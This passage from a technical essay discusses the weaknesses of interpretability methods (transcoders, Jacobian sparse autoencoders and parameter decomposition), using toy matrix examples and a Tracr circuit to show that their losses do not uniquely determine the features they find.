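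A transcoder for the squaring layer would have to reproduce only x², so its loss would not depend on the nine directions of activation that do not affect the output. It could build x² from ReLUs in more than one way. The original neurons bend the output at the whole numbers, but a transcoder with 11 latents could bend it at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, with the same largest error of 0.25. Latents that bend it at the whole numbers would match the neurons that compute x², but they would be no more faithful to the function.

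Transcoders can also reflect structure in the data that the network doesn't use. If the inputs lie on a curve in a plane and the MLP only rotates the plane, a sparse transcoder could still divide the curve into segments, as an SAE would, and write the rotated segments to its output. A reader raised this objection to Chughtai and Bushnaq, who had recommended transcoders as a step in the right direction. They agreed that ordinary transcoders share this problem with SAEs and are no better at finding separate colour and shape features.

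### Sparse connections between two dictionaries

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that trains two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and the other on its output, and includes the connections between their latents in the loss. Both are TopK SAEs, with k active latents per token. To map the first SAE's coefficients to the second's, the method reconstructs the MLP's input, applies the MLP, and encodes the result with the second SAE. Each entry in the Jacobian of this map is the slope of one output latent with respect to one input latent.

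The loss is the sum of the two reconstruction errors and a penalty on the size of the Jacobian's entries. Only k latents are active on each side, so at most k² entries are nonzero for any token, and the penalty is divided by k². The penalty is meant to make each input latent affect only a few output latents, and each output latent depend on only a few input latents.

This penalty uses the network's computation but doesn't always determine the dictionaries. If the MLP were linear, with y = Wx, any input dictionary D could be paired with an output dictionary made of the columns of WD, rescaled to length one, and each input latent would affect exactly one output latent. The penalty would therefore not help choose D, even though W is fixed. For blue squares and red circles, both dictionaries could have one latent for each combination of colour and shape, or both could have separate latents for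 colour and shape, and the connections would be one-to-one either way. Only the combined latents are possible with k = 1, while k = 2 also allows the separate ones, so the researcher's choice of k limits which dictionaries are possible, regardless of the Jacobian.

A real MLP is nonlinear, and most changes of basis don't commute with a ReLU. Some input dictionaries will therefore have sparser connections than others, which helps the penalty distinguish between them. Measuring how much this reduces the variation between seeds requires comparing multiple runs, not just finding a sparse Jacobian in one.

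### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum of components, W = P₁ + P₂ + …, with the aim that only a few components are needed on any one input. Shi and colleagues treat parameter decomposition as a separate family of methods, alongside probes, sparse dictionaries and methods such as transcoders that replace part of a network.

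Two methods introduced in 2025 split a network's weights into components. Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. Its loss has three aims: the components must add up to the trained weights, the few largest contributors must reproduce the output alone, and each component should be simple, as measured by something close to matrix rank. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses only rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small trained function estimates how important each component is for the current input. Training then scales down the unimportant components by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

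The first requirement, that the components add up to the network's weights, ties the result to the network more closely than an SAE's loss does. But a matrix can be written as a sum in many ways. The two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of one component that reads and writes along (1, 0) and another that does so along (0, 1). It is also the sum of two components that do so along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If every input lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs one active component per input and the second needs two, so sparsity selects the first. If the inputs fill the plane evenly, neither split has an advantage.

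Structure that the network ignores can also return. Suppose W = [1, 0; 0, 0], which keeps the first number and discards the second, and suppose every input is a positive multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). The simplest decomposition has W as its only component. But W is also the sum of

A = [½, ½; 0, 0] and B = [½, −½; 0, 0]

Component A gives the right output for multiples of (1, 1), where B gives zero, and the reverse holds for multiples of (1, −1). W alone and the pair A and B both use rank-one components and need exactly one per input, but the pair distinguishes between inputs that the layer treats identically. Counting the total number of components favours W alone, but the researcher has to add that count to the objective or use another measure that includes it.

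The attribution-based method was also sensitive to its hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the weight of each term in the loss. Researchers developed the stochastic version partly because of this sensitivity and the amount of computation the earlier method needed. Less sensitivity makes results easier to repeat, but two runs that agree could still share a bias that comes from the loss.

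### Interactions depend on the variables

Methods that look for sparse interactions face a further difficulty, because whether two variables interact depends on which other variables the description includes. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) shows this with Tracr, which compiles programs into transformer weights. The computation is therefore known in advance, and a researcher can change the basis used to describe it without changing the circuit.

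One of the circuits detects a particular pair of tokens in sequence. The compiler's own basis includes a variable for the completed detection, so an additive model, which sums a separate effect for each variable, describes the detector's effect. A restricted basis contains only the current and previous tokens, and in it the same computation requires an interaction between them. Let a and b be 1 when the respective token is the right one and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 only if both are 1. An additive model can't represent this, because if it gives 0 when (a, b) is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), it must also give 0 for (1, 1). As a control, *Mechanistic Tomography* uses a circuit that depends only on the current token, which an additive model predicts perfectly in both bases.

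A penalty on interactions favours adding the completed detector to the list of variables, while a penalty on the number of variables favours leaving it out. The circuit doesn't determine how many extra variables to accept for each interaction removed, so that depends on the weights in the objective.
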